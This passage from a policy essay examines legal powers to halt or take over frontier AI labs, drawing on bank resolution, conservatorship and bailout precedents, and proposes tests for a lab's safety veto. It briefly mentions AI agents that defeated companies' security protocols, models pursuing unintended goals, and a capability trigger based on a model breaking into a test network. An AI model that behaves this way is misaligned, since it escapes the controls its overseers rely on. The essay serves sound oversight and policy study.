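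California's proposal is the least detailed. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a review through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The review's recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would also have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

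| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October version | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | A threat to 50 people or $1 billion of property | An "emergency", undefined in the summary |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The state |
| Appeal | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court decides before the order | None in the summary |
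| Evidence the company must keep | Weights and operating records | None reported | None in the summary, apart from incident reports |
| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | Talks with lawmakers | Recommendations, with legislation promised |
| Who runs the company afterward | No provision | None reported | None in the summary |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. On November 19, three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence is required, so whoever holds the power will have to decide what the term means during the crisis.

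A separate dispute could decide whether California can act. The original text of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from putting new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. Planned changes summarized in November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month.

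None of these proposals provides for anyone to run the company after it stops. The Kill Switch Act comes closest, because under it, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier model. But the same managers would make the switch, they would have the same investors and bills, and nobody would lend the company money if customers left. Officials who expected to take the blame for a lab's collapse might therefore decide that an incident was less serious than it looked.

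### Three ways to run somebody else's company

Governments have taken over companies that they dared not close. Three cases show how differently this can work.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, and in 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of the country's mortgages. That July, Congress created a new regulator and let it appoint itself conservator of either company. A conservator takes over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, but the company continues to exist. Insolvency is one of the twelve grounds the law lists for appointing a conservator. Others include unsafe practices, hiding records from the regulator, defying its orders, and the consent of the company's board.

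The regulator took over both companies on September 6, 2008, with their boards' consent, and replaced their chief executives. The Treasury eventually put in about $191 billion in return for a special class of shares and the right to buy nearly 80 percent of the ordinary ones. Lending continued and the companies became very profitable again, but from 2012 the Treasury took nearly all of their profits, which totaled far more than it had put in. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that a conservator could act in the public's interest even when this was not in the companies' interest. Seventeen years after the takeover, both were still in conservatorship.

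Britain's special administration is narrower. Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.6 million customers, ran out of money in November 2021 when wholesale gas prices soared. The regulator normally moves a failed supplier's customers to a competitor, but Bulb was too large for that. The High Court instead appointed an administrator under a 2011 law, on the ground that Bulb could not pay its debts. Unlike an ordinary administrator, who works mainly for the creditors, Bulb's had to keep customers supplied at the lowest reasonable cost until somebody rescued or bought the business.

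The government lent the money for this. Suppliers usually buy energy in advance at fixed prices, but the government did not let the administrator do so, and the expected cost therefore moved with the market. Official forecasters estimated it at £6.5 billion in November 2022, but gas prices then fell and the government provided only about £3 billion. Octopus, a competitor, bought Bulb's customer business that December, thirteen months after the administration began, and later repaid most of the support.

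A bridge company lasts the shortest time. The temporary bank that the FDIC set up for Silicon Valley Bank's customers in March 2023 sold most of its business to another bank about two weeks later.

| | Conservatorship | Special administration | Bridge company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Bulb | Silicon Valley Bank |
| Legal trigger | Any of twelve grounds, including unsafe practices | Inability to pay debts, confirmed by a court | A regulator closes the bank |
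| Who paid | The Treasury, which later got back more | The government, and then the buyer | Other banks |
| How long it lasted | Over seventeen years | Thirteen months | About two weeks |
| How it ended | Still in force in 2025 | Sale to a competitor | Sale to another bank |
| What an AI lab would need | A regulator with technical staff, and a fixed end date | A list of critical functions, and a buyer the overseer trusts | A legal right to move weights, staff and computing contracts over a weekend |

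Conservatorship suits a safety veto best, because the lab may be thriving when the veto is used. A law could let a regulator take over a lab that defied a stop order or hid test results, even if the lab had $200 billion in the bank. Fannie Mae's conservator can also enforce contracts that the other party wants to end because of the takeover, and can cancel burdensome ones by paying limited damages. With the same rights, a lab's conservator could keep cloud suppliers from leaving and drop computing the lab no longer needed, neither of which Anthropic's trustees can do.

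Special administration is a better fit for a lab that has run out of money during a halt, because the administrator has a clear duty to customers. But it usually ends in a sale, and the companies best able to run a frontier lab's models are other frontier labs. Selling Bulb to a competitor did no harm, because customers needed the same gas whoever supplied it. If a lab's administrator sells everything to a rival, d in the threshold model could approach 1. The administrator should therefore be able to sell the customer business without also selling the research division or the newest weights.

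A bridge company would be hardest to justify at a solvent lab. Silicon Valley Bank's shares were worth very little by the time its shareholders lost them, whereas Anthropic was worth roughly $1 trillion at its share sale. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair value for property it takes. The government could avoid most of that payment by appointing a temporary conservator and leaving the shares with their owners, though the owners would probably sue over any lasting loss.

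All three models depend on most employees staying. Mortgage analysts and energy company staff did stay, perhaps because few of them had better offers at the time. AI researchers would get other offers immediately, and no statute could make them work for a conservator. A takeover law should at least exempt the lab from civil service pay limits and let the conservator honor the bonuses and share sales that the lab already promised.

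### Who pays if a lab fails

A public authority would need public money to run a lab, at least as a loan, and American politicians of both parties have promised not to provide any. The argument began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop" to help the company borrow for its expansion. Friar withdrew the remark within a day, according to Quartz. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that the country had at least five major companies making frontier models.

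Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and suggested in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have "no choice but to step in with public funds". In the threshold model, a lab can raise q to deter its overseer, and Warren was describing the same tactic directed at the Treasury. This was a suspicion, and OpenAI's need for computing is enough to explain its contracts. In January 2026 Warren asked Sam Altman when the company would seek a bailout, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

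The promises became more formal in October, when House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution to send failing AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy, according to *House Democrats Propose Letting AI Companies Go Bankrupt* (Uniting Now, 2026). *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Senator Schiff planned a similar resolution.

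*No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) gives the fullest case against a rescue. According to Schiff, the industry will invest nearly $1 trillion in 2026, much of it borrowed through arrangements that hide who bears the risk. Investors may be betting on a rescue like the one in 2008. Banks got billions then, while the average American family lost a third of its wealth between 2007 and 2010. Schiff wants Congress to rule out a rescue now and regulators to reduce the risk and debt before a crisis.

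Those two requests differ greatly in how much they would achieve. A resolution expresses an opinion, which a later Congress can ignore. Suppose a lab's collapse would do 300 units of damage to the rest of the economy, a rescue would cost taxpayers 100, and breaking its promise not to rescue the lab would do the government 20 units of harm through embarrassment and lost votes. The government would rescue the lab, because 300 is more than 120. For investors to believe the promise, the damage from a collapse would have to fall below 120, or the harm from breaking the promise would have to rise above 200. Reducing the industry's debt beforehand would lower the damage from a collapse. Schiff's own history includes an example of what happens without that step, when the officials who had called the mortgage problem contained were begging Congress for a bailout in 2008.

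Ramzanali (2026) argues in *After the AI Crash* that the damage could be very large. AI companies, chipmakers and cloud suppliers own parts of one another, so a problem at one can spread quickly. Pension funds and life insurers have lent to data centers through private funds. A fall as severe as the dot-com crash could wipe out over $20 trillion of household wealth. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies, but adds that any relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares. The condition is sensible, and in setting it Ramzanali accepts that the government may end up paying.

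A believable refusal to rescue labs could make a safety veto less credible, because lenders who expected no help would withdraw sooner when an overseer ordered a halt. If this raised the sturdier lab's q from 0.2 to 0.5, its overseer's threshold would rise from 5 to 12.5 percent. Ordinary bankruptcy would also put the weights up for sale to the highest bidder. A government can avoid much of this by refusing to protect shareholders and bondholders while promising to fund critical functions and the security of the weights. This promise is also easier to keep than a refusal of all help, because keeping it would hurt the public less. The resolutions' supporters could accept it and still hold to their main point, that investors should bear their own losses.

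A ban on bailouts would leave disaster relief in place. Economists use the term charity hazard for people's tendency to buy too little insurance because they expect the state or charities to help after a disaster. Paul Raschky and colleagues (2013) studied flood insurance in Austria, where homeowners could count on partial relief, and Germany, where politicians decided on relief after each flood. They found that expecting relief discouraged people from buying insurance, especially in Austria, where relief was more certain.

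An AI lab differs from these homeowners because most of the victims of a disaster it caused would be other people. But the kinds of public help Trout lists would still benefit the lab. If the government treats the injured and rebuilds the power grid, victims have less to claim from the company, which can't pay more than it owns anyway. The lab therefore has too little reason to insure itself or hold a reserve. Refusing aid to victims would be cruel, and nobody would believe the threat. A better answer is to charge labs in advance, through compulsory insurance or a levy that rises with the danger of their work. American banks already pay for deposit insurance this way.

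### Supervising the whole industry

Bank regulators can close a bank over a weekend partly because they have supervised it for years. No American authority knows a frontier lab that well. A public conservator that first saw the lab's contracts and security systems on the day of the takeover would depend on the managers it was supposed to replace.

Several proposals would create a permanent supervisor. The updated FRONTIER Act would set up an Office of AI Security, and Bureau of AI reports that it would guarantee independent reviewers access inside the companies. A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent commission to regulate frontier companies (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Ramzanali wants a new federal agency and a law that separates AI developers from data center owners, modeled on the 1933 Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from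 securities trading.

Separation would help an overseer by preventing Amazon, Google and Microsoft from supplying a lab's computing, owning part of it and competing for its staff all at once. But a lab would then have no rich parent company to pay for a pause, and having one is the main advantage of Google's AI division. Ramzanali would also create a public cloud from data centers that lose their owners in a crash. A conservator could use it to run an older model for hospitals if the lab's private supplier refused to cooperate.

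A supervisor of the whole industry could also greatly reduce d, at least within the country, by ordering all the labs to stop the same kind of training, which no single lab's overseer can do.

### The danger from the authority itself

The people who would hold these powers have already used lesser ones against a lab they disagreed with. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over its limits on military use. That label is meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Press reports in February 2026 said that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private production. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* notes that a federal judge found that the government's conduct was likely illegal retaliation for protected speech.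 Quartz reported in June that the blacklisting was still due to take effect later in the year.

This is only one dispute, and a government may reasonably decline to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But it is strong evidence that officials could misuse a power to take over, because the lab was resisting on safety grounds and they used the most powerful tools they had. Under the Kill Switch Act, a Secretary who wanted to pressure Anthropic in the same way could find that one of its models had pursued an unintended goal, and the resulting order would bind the company while it appealed. If the government had had the power to run the lab, it could have removed the limits that Anthropic refused to remove.

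The law can make it harder for a government to abuse this power. A bank takeover requires three authorities to agree, which is a useful model for the power to run a lab, and at least one of those authorities should be independent of the President. A stop order has to be faster, so one official could issue it, but it would lapse after two weeks unless a judge had confirmed it. The statute should also forbid a conservator from using the models in any way the lab had prohibited before the takeover. These rules would not restrain a government that ignored its courts, but such a government could seize a lab without a statute.

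Public ownership brings a different conflict of interest. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. It is one of the few proposals to specify who would run a lab afterward. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, described in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), would have a public fund take half the shares of the leading AI companies without waiting for them to fail. The government could use the fund's votes and board seats to block harmful decisions.

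Half of Anthropic would have been worth about $500 billion at the November share price. If a halt then cut the price by a fifth, the public fund would lose $100 billion, and the officials on the board would have to explain the loss to voters. Like investors and employees, the government would then lose money when the overseer acts. The Treasury took Fannie Mae's profits for years, which suggests that governments find such income hard to give up. Nationalizing a failed lab would avoid part of this problem, because its shares would be worth little, but the government would still own a powerful model and might want to use it.

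Voters might also push an elected official to stop a model too readily after a frightening incident, especially if the lost benefits were hard to see. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cites a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

The last danger is that work moves abroad. An American order does not bind a foreign lab, and nobody can recall weights that a company has already published for download. The TechRound commentator concludes from this that AI lacks the central point of control a kill switch needs, which is true of open models but not of the most capable American ones. A stop order would mainly concern the latter, whose weights a few companies keep on machines they or their suppliers control.

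A lab that threatened to leave the country would also struggle to do so quickly. It could not take its data centers, and American export controls cover the best chips and may cover its model weights. The researchers could leave more easily, and a foreign government might pay them well. But the best Chinese models were some months behind the American ones in late 2026, so work that moved to China would probably resume only after a delay. An authority could lengthen that delay by agreeing with other governments to recognize each other's stop orders, as bank regulators have tried to do for failing banks. Without such an agreement, the authority should treat the risk of work moving abroad as a reason to act early, before the knowledge needed to repeat the work has spread.

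## Testing the plan and judging whether it is believed

A plan for surviving a veto can look complete and still fail on the first day. Large American banks began filing resolution plans in 2012, and regulators took four years to agree that any were inadequate. In 2014 the FDIC judged eleven banks' plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the banks faced no penalties.

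In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both rejected the plans of five large banks and gave the banks until October 1 to fix them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* lists the faults in those five plans.

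| Bank | Main faults | What regulators demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Poor estimates of the cash each important subsidiary would need; vague triggers for filing for bankruptcy | A working cash model and a project plan for the triggers |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Shared services not fully identified; doubtful assumptions about a bridge bank; slow progress in simplifying its subsidiaries | A map of critical services, and a corrected or different strategy |
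| JPMorgan Chase | Poor cash estimates; too few businesses it could readily sell; no fallback for winding down derivatives; vague triggers | Potential buyers, the cost of actively winding down its derivatives, and triggers tied to specific actions |
| State Street | Shared services not fully identified; weak estimates of capital and cash | A map of critical services and new estimates |
| Wells Fargo | Material errors; shared services not fully identified; an undeveloped plan to sell regional units | Quality control, a map of critical services, and details of each unit for sale |

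Most of these faults were gaps in the banks' knowledge of their own operations. Three banks could not reliably estimate how much cash their subsidiaries would need, and three had not worked out which services their businesses shared. A lab that cannot list every copy of its model weights has the same kind of gap.

Four of the banks satisfied the regulators by the October deadline. Wells Fargo corrected its errors but not the problems with its shared services and structure, so the agencies restricted its growth that December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), they would have frozen the size of its nonbank and broker-dealer businesses if its next attempt had also failed. A year later, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) reported no deficiencies at any of the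 eight largest banks, though four had shortcomings. A short deadline and a penalty that could not cause a run seem to have achieved more than several years of confidential comments.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016) notes that the agencies also published their letters to the banks for the first time in 2016, with limited redactions. None of the five banks suffered a run afterward. They were healthy at the time, which is a good reason to publish such failures early, while the institution is still healthy.

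### Testing what a bank can do

Regulators later began testing whether banks could carry out their plans. While reviewing Citigroup's 2023 plan, they asked it to simulate closing out its derivatives under different economic conditions from those in the plan. Citigroup had to do this once quickly and again after it had time to check the figures. The Federal Reserve (2024) told the bank that its systems could not handle the new scenario and that unreliable data made its estimates of the capital and cash it needed materially wrong. Only the FDIC considered this a deficiency, so it counted as a shortcoming. The review also found shortcomings at three other banks. JPMorgan, for example, could not update some economic conditions in its calculations, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

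By May 2026 all four had fixed these weaknesses, and the agencies found no shortcomings in the latest plans of the eight largest American banks or 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). But the Federal Reserve (2026) reminded Citigroup that it still had an unresolved data shortcoming from its 2021 plan. *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, notes that regulators now leave it to banks to examine their own capabilities more critically. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reported that FDIC board member Jonathan Gould abstained from the vote to release the letters because he sees problems in the planning process.

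The Bank of England publishes its findings on each of Britain's eight major banks. Its first assessment, in 2022, found shortcomings at three, according to ICAEW's *UK bank resolvability*. The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) found one shortcoming, at Standard Chartered, and areas for improvement at five banks. The shortcoming concerned Standard Chartered's ability to plan a restructuring, according to XM's *Top UK lenders could be wound down in a crisis without bailouts*.

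The 2024 assessment included timed tests. Each bank had three business days to produce the documents an independent valuer would need. On each of two dates, it also had 24 hours to forecast its cash needs over 180 days, assuming that it entered resolution on day 90 in one forecast and day 65 in the other.

But each bank chose its own scenario for the forecasts, and the tests did not measure whether it had enough money. The Bank of England gave no pass or fail, because it regards resolvability as a spectrum. It also did not assess whether the authorities themselves were ready, although Swiss officials' reluctance to use Credit Suisse's plan had mattered at least as much as anything Credit Suisse had failed to prepare. The Bank of England then said it expected to postpone the next round by a year, to 2026–27, partly because the banks had made progress.

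### A test program for a lab

A lab could adapt these methods into five tests, each run yearly. The pass marks below are proposals, and some would probably need changing after the first few rounds.

| Test | Method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | The overseer chooses the hour without warning | All access ends within 90 minutes, including through resellers, and every critical customer is working again within the time it said it could tolerate |
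| Dismissing a leader | Staff, a stand-in successor and the computing supplier respond to a simulated removal | Two people remain for every essential job even in an exodus, and the supplier confirms service in writing within 24 hours |
| Cash | The overseer sets a scenario and then changes it | A forecast within 24 hours that is within 10 percent of a later, checked version, and enough money for the halt plus 90 days |
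| Contracts | Outside lawyers compare the signed contracts with the plan | No missing clause in any contract that a critical function relies on |
| Publication | An outside reviewer reports every result | Failures appear within 30 days, and the lab passes a repeat test within six months |

A model the lab already plans to retire is ideal for the withdrawal test, because the lab loses little extra by switching it off everywhere. The 90 minutes match the time Anthropic reportedly had in June 2026.

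The dismissal test is harder to make realistic. An outside firm could ask staff privately whether they would stay, and whether their answer depends on what their colleagues do. Suppose that of 300 essential employees, 45 would leave and 105 would stay whatever their colleagues did, and the other 150 would do what they expected most of the others to do. The lab would lose either 45 people or 195. The lab should pass only if the 105 could guard the weights and keep critical services running.

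Some employees will exaggerate their willingness to leave to protect a leader they like. The firm should also ask what would change their minds, such as a guaranteed share sale or a published case for the removal. The exercise should simulate removing a different executive each year.

In the cash test, the lab should have to forecast its cash under a scenario it did not choose, such as a 90-day halt in which revenue halves and a supplier demands early payment. The trust that holds the reserve should also make a small real payment on the overseer's instruction alone, because the reserve is of little use if the bank also requires the finance chief's signature.

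Contracts often differ from what a plan assumes. The Bank of England found that several Barclays contracts lacked "resolution-resilient language", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Confident in UK Banks’ Crisis Plans*. A lab's lawyers should read every contract behind a critical function and a random sample of the rest. If they find no faults in a sample of 60, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in twenty of the others are faulty.

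The reviewer should withhold details that would help an attacker, but the lab should not be able to edit the findings. If the lab fails a repeat test, the overseer should be able to stop it from starting a larger training run until it passes, much as regulators limited Wells Fargo's growth.

The overseer needs testing too. An outside firm could give it files of mixed evidence about invented models and 72 hours to decide in writing whether to stop each model. Some files should describe harmless models, so that an overseer that stops everything will fail. Such a drill can expose slow procedures and poor technical judgment, but it can't show how the overseer would behave when 700 employees are threatening to resign.

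### What labs rehearse now

Labs hold emergency exercises, but the published accounts describe emergencies other than the use of a safety veto. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately preparing for the political reaction to an AI disaster. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water, and many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

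The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and grades the labs, looked for published containment plans. According to its *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), one company could return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. That company had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and its written plan included a trigger threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. The institute found no public plan for another company.

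These exercises could help a lab contain an accident that its managers want to contain. None of the accounts mentions a rehearsal in which an overseer stops work that the chief executive wants to continue. A lab may have held one privately, but a secret rehearsal does little to convince staff and investors that the overseer would act.

### Writing a trigger that is hard to argue away

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A promise to pause if a model poses "unacceptable risk" also lacks a clear threshold, so managers can always argue that the risk is acceptable, that somebody else should decide, or that another month of testing would settle the matter.

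A stronger trigger might block a release if the model breaks into a specified test network in at least 15 of 50 attempts, with its safeguards off and an outside tester running the trial. The tester must tell the overseer's chair within 24 hours. The chair then has 72 hours to confirm the block or publish a signed explanation for lifting it, and the block stands if the chair does neither.

This trigger has an observable condition, a named decider and a deadline. If the decider doesn't act, they must give a written reason, which others can compare with what happens later. Because the block is automatic, an overseer who is afraid to block a model has to put their name to a decision to release it.

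The trigger is wrong less often when it is based on more attempts. Suppose the lab wants to block models that succeed 40 percent of the time and allow those that succeed 20 percent of the time. A rule that blocks any model with at least 3 successes in 10 attempts would miss the dangerous model 17 percent of the time and wrongly block the safer one 32 percent of the time. With a threshold of 15 in 50, these errors fall to about 5 and 6 percent. The rule must also count every trial. A lab that could repeat the 10-attempt test five times and report only the run with the fewest successes would get the dangerous model through 60 percent of the time.

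In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud suppliers and government agencies would file time-stamped plans that state what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. An organization could also post a bond and lose it if it ignored its trigger. The bond would have to be large, since losing $50 million would not deter a lab from ignoring its trigger if it expected a delay to cost $1 billion. Labs may also resist the registry because vague promises leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

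### What happened when banks got strict triggers

American bank law has had triggers of this kind since the early 1990s. Under the prompt corrective action rules, a bank that falls below any of several capital ratios has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and its growth is limited in the meantime. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, its regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship. The regulator can do something else only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that would work better. It must reconsider that decision every 90 days, and after about a year the exceptions become much narrower. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund a material amount, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank.

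The rules probably changed banks' behavior. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios faster after the rules took effect. But the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund during the financial crisis, because capital usually falls only after a bank is in serious trouble. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White (2017) studied 433 commercial banks that closed between 2007 and 2014 and estimated that closing them earlier could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of what the failures cost the FDIC.

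Much of the delay had moved to the period before the trigger applied. A bank that is slow to admit its loans have gone bad can report healthy capital for months, and a sympathetic regulator can help it. In May 2008 the regulator of IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, let it count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank "well capitalized" on paper. IndyMac failed that July and cost the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

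An AI lab could similarly delay a dangerous-capability test, or run it on an early version of the model. The trigger should therefore also apply if the overseer has not received the test results by a fixed point in training, and training should stop until they arrive. Someone other than the managers should choose which version is tested, because the managers know which one is likely to pass.

### Signs that nobody believes in the veto

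The clearest warning sign is that the overseer hears about decisions only after they are final. An outside reviewer can check for this by comparing the date the overseer received each model's test results with the date the lab promised the model to customers. An urgent security fix may justify an exception, but if the promises regularly come first, managers are not allowing for the possibility of a veto.

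It is nearly as worrying when a lab changes a rule just before the rule would bind, as when Anthropic dropped its binding pause commitment. The change may be innocent, because tests go out of date and a rule written two years earlier may measure the wrong thing. Its timing and direction help show whether it is. A lab that proposes a replacement before seeing the results, and makes the rule stricter in some respects, deserves more trust than one that only loosens the rule after a model has failed.

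An overseer who never uses a small power, such as delaying a release, is easier to misread. If one release in twenty deserved a delay, an overseer who was always willing to order one would still have a 36 percent chance of ordering none in twenty releases. If one in five deserved it, the chance would be about 1 percent. Managers may also change their plans as soon as the overseer asks a question, which makes a formal order unnecessary. The reviewer should therefore look for releases that the lab postponed or altered after such questions, and for models that came close to a trigger.

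Investors' apparent indifference is the most misleading sign that the veto isn't believed. Suppose they see a 5 percent chance that the overseer will use the veto in the next year, and think its use would cut the lab's value by 20 percent. The veto should then lower the share price by only 1 percent, which is too little to detect among the price's other movements. Investors may also be calm because they expect the lab to survive a veto, as a good plan is meant to ensure.

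Bonds that convert into shares when the overseer uses the veto would give better evidence of whether investors believe it will be used. If these bonds paid one percentage point more than the lab's ordinary bonds, and investors expected to lose a quarter of their money on conversion, that would imply they put the chance of a veto at no more than about 4 percent a year. Until a lab issues such bonds, its sales contracts may be more revealing than its share price. A lab that expects its overseer to act will reserve the right to postpone a launch on safety grounds, so one that promises a fixed date with penalties for delay probably doesn't expect a veto.
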